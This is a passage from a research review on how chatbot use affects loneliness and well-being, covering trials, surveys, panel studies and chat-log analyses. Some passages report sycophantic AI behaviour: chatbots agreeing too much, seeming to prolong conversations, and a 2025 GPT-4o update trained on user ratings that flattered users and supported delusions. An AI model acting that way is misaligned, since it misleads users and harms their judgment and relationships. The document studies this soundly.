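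The 2020 trial found larger benefits for people who started out in a worse emotional state. Allcott and colleagues later used a sample many times larger and found no significant difference in benefit between these people and others, or between heavier and lighter users. The finding about older ChatGPT accounts comes from a single trial of moderate size and could also disappear in a larger one.

### The price of giving it up

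Economists often value a free service by asking people how much they would want to be paid to give it up, as Fréget and colleagues did in the French trial. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that half of users would stop for about $11. The mean was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more, and 12% turned down even $500. Across 115 million users, that mean comes to $172 billion a year. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up AI.

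These sums can be read as showing that AI does people a great deal of good, since a user knows better than any researcher which letters it writes for her and how long they used to take. But a price can also include the discomfort of breaking a habit. Suppose two users both ask for $100. One would lose $100 worth of help with her work, while the other would lose $30 worth and wants another $70 to put up with a month of restless evenings. Their prices are the same, even though the second might be glad a year later to have stopped.

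In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate how much of people's social media use comes from habit and weak self-control. They use a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, as one would expect if the habit had weakened. Other participants could set daily limits that blocked an app once they reached them. 89% did so without being paid, and on average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that they didn't trust themselves to stop without it.

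The economists calculated from these results that participants would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. In an earlier article on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) reported that people seemed inattentive to how habits form and only partly aware of their lack of self-control. If so, they can't fully allow for either when they name a price.

A service can still be valuable when people overuse it. Allcott and colleagues put the annual cost of weak self-control over social media at about $20 billion for the United States, while estimates of the value of a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Those larger figures rest mostly on the prices people demand to give up a platform, so they may partly reflect habit. There seems to be no similar breakdown for chatbots. After the AI trial, people in the fourteen-day group reported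 using AI much less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The records covered only 326 people and one product, so it is unclear whether the break weakened a habit or only changed how people described it.

How much money people want for leaving a platform can also depend on what everyone else is doing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered American college students real money to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked the students what it would be worth to them to have all participants at their university leave together, and promised to carry this out if enough signed up. The table gives users' average answers.

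| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | wants $59 | wants $47 |
| She leaves after the others have agreed to | wants $40 | wants $36 |
| Everyone leaves together, including her | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

These students wanted money to leave the platform on their own, yet they would have paid to get rid of it altogether. The most common reason they gave for still using it was fear of missing out. By contrast, the students still placed a large positive value on navigation and map apps even when everyone would lose them. The exact sums are uncertain, since a 2024 revision put the payments at $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. The final version, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, still finds that users would on average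 be better off without the platforms.

Like a map, a chatbot can be useful to someone whether or not her friends use it. But people may still feel pressure to keep up at work and at school. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* describes a study in which parents would pay $1.83 more for a teenager's AI subscription for each additional 10% of local teenagers who used AI. An increase from 20% to 80% would add about $11. Some parents may have feared that their child would fall behind, while others may have taken other families' choices as evidence that AI is useful.

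Chatbot use can also cause social harm that no individual can avoid by stopping alone. If everyone at an office asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, someone who gives it up still has colleagues who are out of the habit of talking things over. If everyone stopped together, they might gain more company than the AI trial suggests.

High prices and a small rise in loneliness are therefore compatible. A user could reasonably accept being 0.10 SD lonelier in return for several hours of help a week if she knew about the trade, but her price doesn't show that she knows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the best predictor of people's prices. If those prices reflected what AI does for people's social lives, the heaviest users should have had the least to gain from stopping. But in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell about as much for heavy daily users as for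 light ones.

### Taking a break oneself

A user who wants to know how a chatbot affects her could stop using it for two weeks. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed ten people in South Korea who tried something similar for four working days. All were frequent users who depended on AI for work or study, and six were students. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use AI.

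During the four days without AI, tasks often took longer than the participants had expected, so they seem to have underestimated how much AI had been speeding them up. METR's programmers had overestimated this, though nobody timed the Korean participants. Several felt that work they had done alone was more their own. Asking other people for help seemed embarrassing at first, but two of the ten said that people were more helpful than AI. One participant realized that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

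Some participants also put tasks off until the study was over. This makes a break look easier than it is, because people may have free evenings in the second week only because they left work for the third. Anyone trying a break can account for this by keeping a list of what they postpone.

In two weeks without the chatbot, a user can learn which tasks she can't do alone, whom she turns to instead, and how much she misses it. If she writes down beforehand how bad she expects the evenings to be, she can check whether she was reluctant to stop because she overestimated how bad they would be. She could also notice a large effect on her mood or sleep. But she couldn't distinguish an effect on loneliness as small as the trial's average from her ordinary ups and downs. Counting the people she sees would give her a slightly better chance of detecting an effect, since contact changed more than loneliness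 did in the trial, but one birthday party could change the count more than the chatbot does.

The timing of a break matters too. Someone who stops using a chatbot after a miserable week would probably have felt better anyway, and she may then blame the chatbot for the misery. She could avoid this by choosing two fortnights in advance and tossing a coin to decide which one to spend without it. Some effects may also appear late. In the trial, people who had stopped for fourteen days felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, but only in the survey two weeks after they were free to use AI again.

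A user can also give up one kind of chatbot use and keep the rest. Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues stopped using AI for everything, so the trial can't show whether the recipes, the work questions or the occasional personal conversations had been keeping people apart from one another. Someone worried about her evening talks with a chatbot can give those up and still use it to fix her spreadsheets. She will then have fewer reasons to miss it that are unrelated to company, so whatever she notices will be easier to interpret.

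## Surveys and panels of existing users

In most trials so far, people talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Surveys reach people who started on their own, including those who would turn down $40 a week to stop. But survey researchers don't decide who uses a chatbot, so they have no control group to show how users would have done without it.

### What users report

In May 2026, researchers at Elon University surveyed 1,505 American adults, 1,163 of whom used chatbots. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 51% of the users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, 39% thought they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. Yet users were much more likely to say that AI had improved their abilities than worsened them.

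| Ability or trait | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% |
| Self-confidence | 37% | 7% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% |

Only 8% said their critical thinking had got worse, so at least 31% of users must think they are becoming too dependent on chatbots but their critical thinking has not suffered. They could be right, since someone can rely on a calculator without forgetting how to add. But the Turkish students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 also noticed no loss, even though they did worse on the exam.

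The 22% figure for users who had felt manipulated is also hard to interpret. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot quietly argue against people's opinions for eight weeks, they barely noticed. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw bias mostly in chatbots that disagreed with them. Some of the 22% may therefore have used a chatbot that only contradicted them, and some of the other 78% may have missed real attempts to influence them.

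Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes another Elon survey from the same month, of 1,000 people who used chatbots for social or emotional purposes. The survey defined these purposes broadly, including amusement, and 53% of participants did not consider AI a friend. After conversations, 77% often or sometimes felt better and 16% often or sometimes felt worse. When asked about the chatbot's faults, 35% said it agreed with them too much at times, 27% said it seemed to want to keep them talking, and 7% said it made them feel lonely.

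The 77% fits the short experiments, in which talking to a chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness. The 7% is weaker evidence that chatbots rarely make people lonelier. If a chatbot made everyone 0.1 SD lonelier over several months, few users would notice, and the survey answers might look much the same. A fifth of participants had asked AI whether their AI use was healthy or dependent. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the reply may depend on how they phrase the question.

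In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). In most countries, the most common rating of these relationships was medium. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. The gap may reflect what people expect of a companion, or how they use rating scales, more than how good chatbots are in each country.

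Gallup also asked about scrolling through online content, which six in ten young people often or always do when they are lonely. Those who scrolled rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. Both groups may be right that they felt better at the time, but their ratings don't show who will be less lonely a month later. Ratings of AI companions could have the same weakness.

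Some reported benefits are too rare for a trial to detect but too important to dismiss. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* discusses a survey, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) credited Replika with curbing their suicidal thoughts. As a guide to the product, the survey is now mostly of historical interest because Replika relied on GPT-3 at the time.

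Nobody can check what would have happened to those thirty students without Replika. Suicidal crises often pass, so some students may have credited it with a recovery that would have come anyway. A survey of living users also can't show whether a chatbot contributed to anyone's death. But a trial could miss large benefits or severe harms that affect few users. If Replika improved the lives of 3% of its users by one SD and did nothing for the rest, the average benefit would be 0.03 SD, half the smallest effect that the large French trial could reliably detect.

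### Other people's chatbots

People are more pessimistic about chatbots' effects on others than about the effects on themselves. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports what the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's June health survey said about people who turn to chatbots for support.

| Answer | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
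|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots do more to hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| They do more to help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% saying that chatbots do more to hurt and 23% that they do more to help. Most of these pessimists were probably not speaking from experience, since only one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026). In the same June survey, nearly everyone who had used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful, but help with understanding a lab result is very different from help with loneliness.

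The public's view of how chatbots affect loneliness is closer to the results of the French trial than one might guess from how pleasant participants found their conversations. Outsiders still aren't necessarily good judges, because they may have been thinking of a few terrible cases in the news, which are poor evidence about the average user. Their pessimism about depression would also be wrong for Therabot, the therapy chatbot whose users improved more than people on a waiting list.

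In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, in which people think media messages influence others more than themselves. One explanation is that people like to think of themselves as hard to fool. Another is that a person knows her own reasons for doubting an advertisement but can't see anyone else's. The effect often reverses for desirable influences, and people expect to gain more than others do.

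Researchers have compared how people judge their own chatbot use with how they judge other people's, but mostly in general terms. In *I see a double-edged sword*, a national survey of 1,004 Americans, respondents thought they would benefit more from ChatGPT than other people would, and that they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently. The gap in perceived skill depended on how much respondents thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work* describes research in which people said they used AI for inspiration but assumed that others used it to outsource their work.

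Companionship might be different, because studies of social robots suggest that people expect the robots to benefit others more than themselves. Someone might similarly think a companion chatbot would be good for an isolated widower but not want to talk to one herself.

No one seems to have asked users of companion chatbots how the chatbots affect their own loneliness and other users' loneliness, then compared both answers with a measured effect. Suppose users think, on average, that chatbots make them 0.2 SD less lonely but make other users 0.1 SD lonelier. Both averages describe the same group, so at least one must be wrong. A trial could test both. If it found that the group had become 0.1 SD lonelier, for example, users would have been right about others but wrong about themselves.

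When people answer in words instead of amounts, they can rate a chatbot's effect on themselves as better than its effect on users overall without being mistaken. If a chatbot badly harms five users and has no effect on the other 95, those 95 can truthfully say that it doesn't harm them but does more harm than good overall.

Respondents to the Elon companion survey rarely blamed their chatbot for loneliness, but most of them predicted that AI would increase isolation and loneliness in society. This is close to a comparison between self and others, except that the prediction was about the future, when AI may be more capable and more people may use it for company. A user can consistently believe that her own chatbot is harmless today and that better, more widely used chatbots will make society lonelier.

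### What people say they use it for

Someone who uses a chatbot for fun will probably judge it by how fun it is. If it has also become her confidant, she may never ask how it affects her other relationships. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) compared people's stated reasons for using a chatbot with how they described it and what they wrote to it.

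The researchers surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, mentors, romantic partners and characters they created. Of these, 237 also shared chat logs containing 464,687 messages. Language models summarized and classified the conversations, and human checkers agreed with 93% of the classifications. The last column of the table shows how companion use related to well-being when the researchers held intensity of use constant.

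| Sign of companion use | Share of people | Relation to well-being (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main purpose | 11.8% | −0.48 |
| Described the chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% | −0.32 |
| Had at least one companion-like conversation in the logs | 92.9% of those who shared logs | −0.27 |

The coefficient from the logs is based on the proportion of a person's conversations that were companion-like, not on whether they had any. Its size therefore can't be compared directly with the other two, but all three have the same sign.

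The difference between 11.8% and 92.9% doesn't mean that most users were mistaken about how they used the chatbot. They had to choose a single main purpose from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity, but one companion-like conversation was enough to put someone in the 92.9%. Someone writing a vampire romance with a chatbot might reasonably call it entertainment, even if the software classified it as companionship. People also chose which conversations to share, and those with lower well-being were more likely to share any.

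The free-text descriptions are better evidence that a single stated purpose misses some of how people use a chatbot. Among people who had chosen a main purpose other than companionship, 46.8% used companionship terms to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Zhang and colleagues also report that only 47.8% of people with other main purposes had a companion-like conversation in their logs, which can't be right if the overall figure is 92.9%. Only about 133 of the 1,131 participants had chosen companionship, so even if all of them had shared logs, the overall figure could not have been higher than about 77%.

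People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, but this association depended on why they used it. The table uses the coefficients for stated main purpose to compare users' well-being with that of an average-intensity user who had another main purpose. Light and heavy use mean one standard deviation below and above average intensity.

| Main purpose | Light use | Average use | Heavy use |
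|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, productivity or curiosity | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |

The gap between companion users and people who used the chatbot for other purposes was widest among heavy users. It widened because heavy users with other purposes were happier than light ones, while heavy companion users were hardly worse off than light companion users. The result therefore gives little reason to think that companion users would feel better if they used the chatbot less.

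The intensity score also makes it harder to interpret the high well-being reported by some heavy users. It combined time spent and number of chatbots used with answers about emotional connection and the role of chatbots in daily life. People who tend to answer survey questions positively could score high on both intensity and well-being. Among users who shared logs, greater intensity was not associated with higher well-being.

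By contrast, companion users who were more willing to disclose personal matters reported lower well-being than those who were less willing. Some of the logs contained talk of suicidal thoughts and childhood trauma. People in distress have more distressing things to disclose, so this correlation could appear whether the conversations harmed them, helped them or had no effect.

### Who turns to a companion

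Lower well-being among companion users could reflect self-selection, in which people who already have lower well-being are more likely to become users. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose for using Character.AI, and they would probably have been lonelier than average without it.

The data contain some evidence of self-selection. The coefficient for companionship as a main purpose was −0.22 instead of −0.48 in a model that controlled for how many people participants could confide in. That model also left out intensity, so self-selection may not explain the whole change. Companion use did not seem to make up for having few confidants. But the survey can't show that companion use made people lonelier, although Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, suggests this in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for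 Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic chatbot use did. This fits the idea that differences between users matter more than the amount of use. However, if heavy use leads to problematic use, controlling for problematic use could hide some of the harm.

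Self-selection can make accurate users look mistaken. Suppose people who take up companion chatbots are already 0.5 SD lonelier than non-users, and the chatbot makes them 0.1 SD less lonely. A survey would then show them still 0.4 SD lonelier than non-users. A researcher who took that gap for the chatbot's effect would wrongly conclude that users who say "it helps me" are mistaken.

Comparing users' opinions with the results of a trial can cause a similar problem, because the people who choose to keep a chatbot may be those who benefit most from it. Suppose it makes them 0.1 SD less lonely but would make most other people lonelier. A trial in a random sample of the population might then find that the chatbot is harmful on average. Users' praise would look too optimistic next to that result, even though they had judged their own cases correctly.

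### Which comes first

Chatbot use and loneliness can also influence each other over time. If a person talks to a chatbot more whenever she is lonely, her use and loneliness will rise together even if the chatbot has no effect on her. Researchers can look for this reverse causation with a panel, a survey of the same people repeated over time.

If L is a person's loneliness and U is her chatbot use, a simple panel analysis estimates two equations at once:

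L₂ = a·L₁ + b·U₁

U₂ = c·U₁ + d·L₁

The subscripts stand for an earlier and a later survey. Both b and d can be positive. A positive b means that among people who started out equally lonely, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier later. A positive d means that among people who used a chatbot equally at the start, the lonelier ones used it more later.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys were four months apart and that 26 to 30% of participants in each had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. Hedrih also reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered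 at least one survey answered all four.

| Measure | Did it predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict it getting worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, when connection was low | No |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. A single question is a crude measure of isolation, because a passing mood can easily change the answer. The broader measure is more stable, so it may have been slow to reflect a change in people's lives. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

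Knowing which came first doesn't show whether it caused the other. Someone whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and be lonelier by July because her husband has left. The researchers asked about major life events such as breakups, which partly addresses this problem, but in March she would have had no breakup to report.

If both findings about isolation are causal, a lonely user could get caught in a cycle. Talking to the chatbot would make her feel better that evening but slightly lonelier over the following months, which would give her more reason to talk to it. She would have trouble noticing the cycle because each conversation would seem to help.

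Reverse causation can mislead both researchers and users. If a user talks to a chatbot more when she is lonely, but it has no effect on her, researchers who mistake the correlation for harm will think she is too optimistic when she denies that it hurts her. She could make the same mistake and become too pessimistic about the chatbot if she notices that she always talks to it in her worst weeks.

### A year later on Character.AI

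Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship later. The single purpose someone gives when she starts using a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how she will use it a year later.

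At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that chatbot use displaces human company. People whose use was one SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each SD less of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 SD lower well-being through reduced contact, a difference a user could hardly notice.

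The surveys were a year apart, but the evidence for displacement comes mostly from the second. Only that survey included questions about in-person time, so the researchers can't tell whether it had fallen. Someone who moved to a new city and lost touch with her friends might have started using chatbots more as a result. Chatbot use in the first survey also did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and later use.

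The French trial and the trial in which people gave up AI are better evidence that chatbots can reduce human contact, because participants were randomly assigned. The Character.AI follow-up suggests that something similar could be happening among people who have used companion characters for a year or more, a group that neither trial set out to study.

### The people who drop out

Most of the 743 people who missed the second survey may have stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them, rather than given up on chatbots. Of the original participants, 60% were no longer active on the site. But those who returned were not a random selection. People with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, as were more intensive users. The odds of returning fell by about 27% for each additional standard deviation in well-being and about 37% for each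 additional standard deviation in intensity of use.

The study may therefore have lost many people who used chatbots heavily and were doing well. Their absence would make heavy use look worse than it was if they continued to do well, and better if heavy use later harmed them. The researchers adjusted for the missing people with a Heckman correction, which uses each person's estimated chance of returning to correct the results. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned, but people who do thousands of paid online tasks may also spend more time alone at home, which could affect their well-being.

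When users quit the chatbot, the effect on estimates of their accuracy is different from when they drop out of the study. In the earlier invented example, 40 of the 50 users the chatbot helped said it helped them, as did 30 of the 50 it harmed. Suppose the other 30 users now quit the chatbot.

| | Before anyone quits | Among those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 70 |
| Say "it helps me" | 70% | 100% |
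| Actually helped | 50% | 57% |
| Bias in the chatbot's favour | 20 points | 43 points |

Of the 50 people the chatbot harmed, 20 left, compared with 10 of the 50 it helped, so users showed some ability to tell help from harm. A survey of only the people who stayed would miss these decisions to leave. It would find no discrimination between help and harm, because everyone who stayed gives the same answer, and it would make users look more than twice as biased as the original group.

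People also quit for reasons other than thinking the chatbot is bad for them. Someone who gains confidence from practising conversations with it may make friends and no longer need it. If many people leave this way, those who stay will be lonelier than those who left, and a survey of current users will make the chatbot look worse than it is. Some former users post about their experiences on Reddit, but researchers also need to hear from those who don't.

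Zhang and colleagues kept the 108 quitters in the follow-up and counted their chatbot use as zero. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were less likely to quit, while those who mainly wanted companionship were neither more nor less likely to. Two surveys a year apart could not show whether the quitters' well-being had been falling before they left, which would suggest that they were responding to harm. Surveying people monthly, including after they quit, would show whether those whose lives were getting worse left first, although some would still have left because of troubles the chatbot had not caused.

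## Ratings, chat logs and heavy users' own accounts

Survey respondents look back over weeks or months. Chatbot companies also collect judgments that take a second to make, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and keep records of the conversations. Researchers can use the ratings and records to compare what users thought of an exchange with what happened in it.

### Approval and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that "disempower" users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, because that depends on what the user valued beforehand and did afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a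 kind that could have these effects.

One language model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and agreeing that there is a government plot counts as severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

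The table shows how often each kind occurred among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

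Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and rarest in technical ones (below 1% for software). Users mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" Many may not have been harmed. For example, someone who has Claude write a difficult message to her brother might send a kinder one than she would have written herself.

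To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User seems to have acted, or judged something, against her own values | Below average |

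In the December conversations, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories still believed them, even though some had lost money or ended relationships.

The ratings come from different conversations and don't follow one person's opinion over time, so they can't quite show that people approve of bad advice until they see the results. The researchers also identified regretted actions partly from expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. They identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with approval.

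The high ratings for conversations that only had potential are more informative, because classifying them depended less on whether the user sounded pleased. If users had found these conversations unpleasant, they would probably have rated them lower. But nobody knows how these users would have rated a less obliging reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

Users may come to regret a message more easily than a belief because they get feedback on it sooner. A user who sends her former partner an angry text will often know within hours that it went badly. Someone who thinks her colleagues are watching her may never get such a clear answer, especially if she treats every coincidence as further proof. Regret can also be mistaken. A user who ends a relationship by text might regret it that evening and decide a month later that it was right.

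The researchers found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in about 1 in 5,600 of the December conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100. They consider these figures lower bounds because users who regret taking Claude's advice have little reason to return and say so.

### Four days in April 2025

Companies also use ratings to train chatbots, so raters' preference for agreeable replies can affect people who never rate a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on ratings contributed to a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT.

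The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, it did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the test results were favourable.

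OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company later said that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

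Average ratings can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose an update raises approval from 80% to 85% among most users but lowers it from 80% to 40% among the 5% who notice the flattery and dislike it. Overall approval still rises to about 83%. The average would also look good if the update harmed people who enjoyed it, because the test measured only whether users liked it.

Some users nevertheless noticed within days what the company's measurements had missed. The change was easier to notice because it was sudden, and anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the two versions. It isn't clear from the complaints what share of users noticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a tiny minority could have produced many complaints.

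Noticing the flattery didn't necessarily protect people from it. A user could laugh at ChatGPT for calling her business plan brilliant and still end up slightly too confident about the plan.

The expert testers' unease was justified, but this is only one case. Testers may often feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine, and companies have little reason to publish those cases.

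### What heavy users said and what they typed

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* compares people's opinions of ChatGPT with how they talked to it. OpenAI's researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT aloud. They counted anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study as a heavy user, even if they sent that many on only one day. About 6,000 heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language they analysed.

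In November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 randomly selected voice users answered a short survey. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. A minority of each group considered it a friend.

The differences were larger in the classifier results. Each classifier used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. For every question, the answer was "yes" more often in heavy users' conversations, and for some it was "yes" more than twice as often.

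Heavy users weren't necessarily hiding anything in the survey, since emotional conversations were concentrated among a few of them. On most questions, the typical heavy user got a "yes" in fewer than 1% of conversations, while a small number got one in more than half. Such a small minority hardly affects an average. If 5% of users moved from "disagree" to "strongly agree" on a five-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.15 points.

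The researchers could directly compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in more of their conversations. So as a group, users described their relationship with ChatGPT fairly accurately. The log study didn't measure whether the relationship was good for them.

The classifiers have several limits:

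- OpenAI checked them against only a small set of examples.
- They worked from written transcripts, so they couldn't hear whether someone was joking or close to tears.
- "Thank you for being here" counts as affectionate language, though some people are simply polite.
- A long conversation has more chances to include one qualifying remark.

The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the heaviest voice users may never have seen it.

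Chat logs can also exaggerate a feature's effect. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the 981-person trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional content. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice.

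The researchers also tracked heavy users over time. Most of those with at least 14 days of use showed little change or became less emotional in their conversations, while a small group became more emotional. The reasons can't be determined from the logs.

### A year before and a year after

Chat logs contain only what people tell the chatbot. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at what Replika users wrote to other people on Reddit. The researchers found people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum on the site.

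The researchers compared these Replika users with three groups of other Reddit users, who had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or in general forums about films and cute animals. Replika users might have differed from these groups from the start, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from how often they posted, which words they used, and how often they had already expressed states such as loneliness and depression, then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

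They also calculated a difference in differences:

(Replika users after − Replika users before) − (others after − others before)

For example, if lonely posts rose from 0.5% to 1.2% of the total among Replika users and from 0.5% to 0.7% among the others, the result would be 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting one increase from the other removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over the two years.

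Each range in the table covers the comparisons with all three groups.

| Posts expressing | Replika users compared with matched users | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 63% to 106% more | +0.44 to +0.58 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 28% to 52% more | +0.61 to +1.39 |
| Depression | 5% less to 15% more | +1.28 to +1.83 |

The last column appears to be in percentage points. If so, the absolute changes are small even where the relative changes look alarming. For example, a rise from one post in 200 expressing loneliness to one in 100 would double the rate but add only half a percentage point. The results for depression are less consistent, since Replika users expressed slightly less of it than users of voice assistants, though that difference could be due to chance.

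Matching can't rule out that something else changed just when people started using Replika. One interviewee had lost his girlfriend and chose a chatbot character who resembled her. Someone like him would write more about grief and loneliness that year with or without a chatbot. Even after matching, the groups differed by up to 0.23 SD on some characteristics, which is within the usual limit for such studies but larger than many of the effects found in chatbot trials.

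The date of someone's first post in a Replika forum is not necessarily the date they started using it. In one post that the researchers paraphrase, a person who was losing friends before trying Replika asks whether it could help with the loneliness and whether it is worth the cost. Another user might have talked to Replika for a year before mentioning it, in which case some of its effects would fall in the "before" period.

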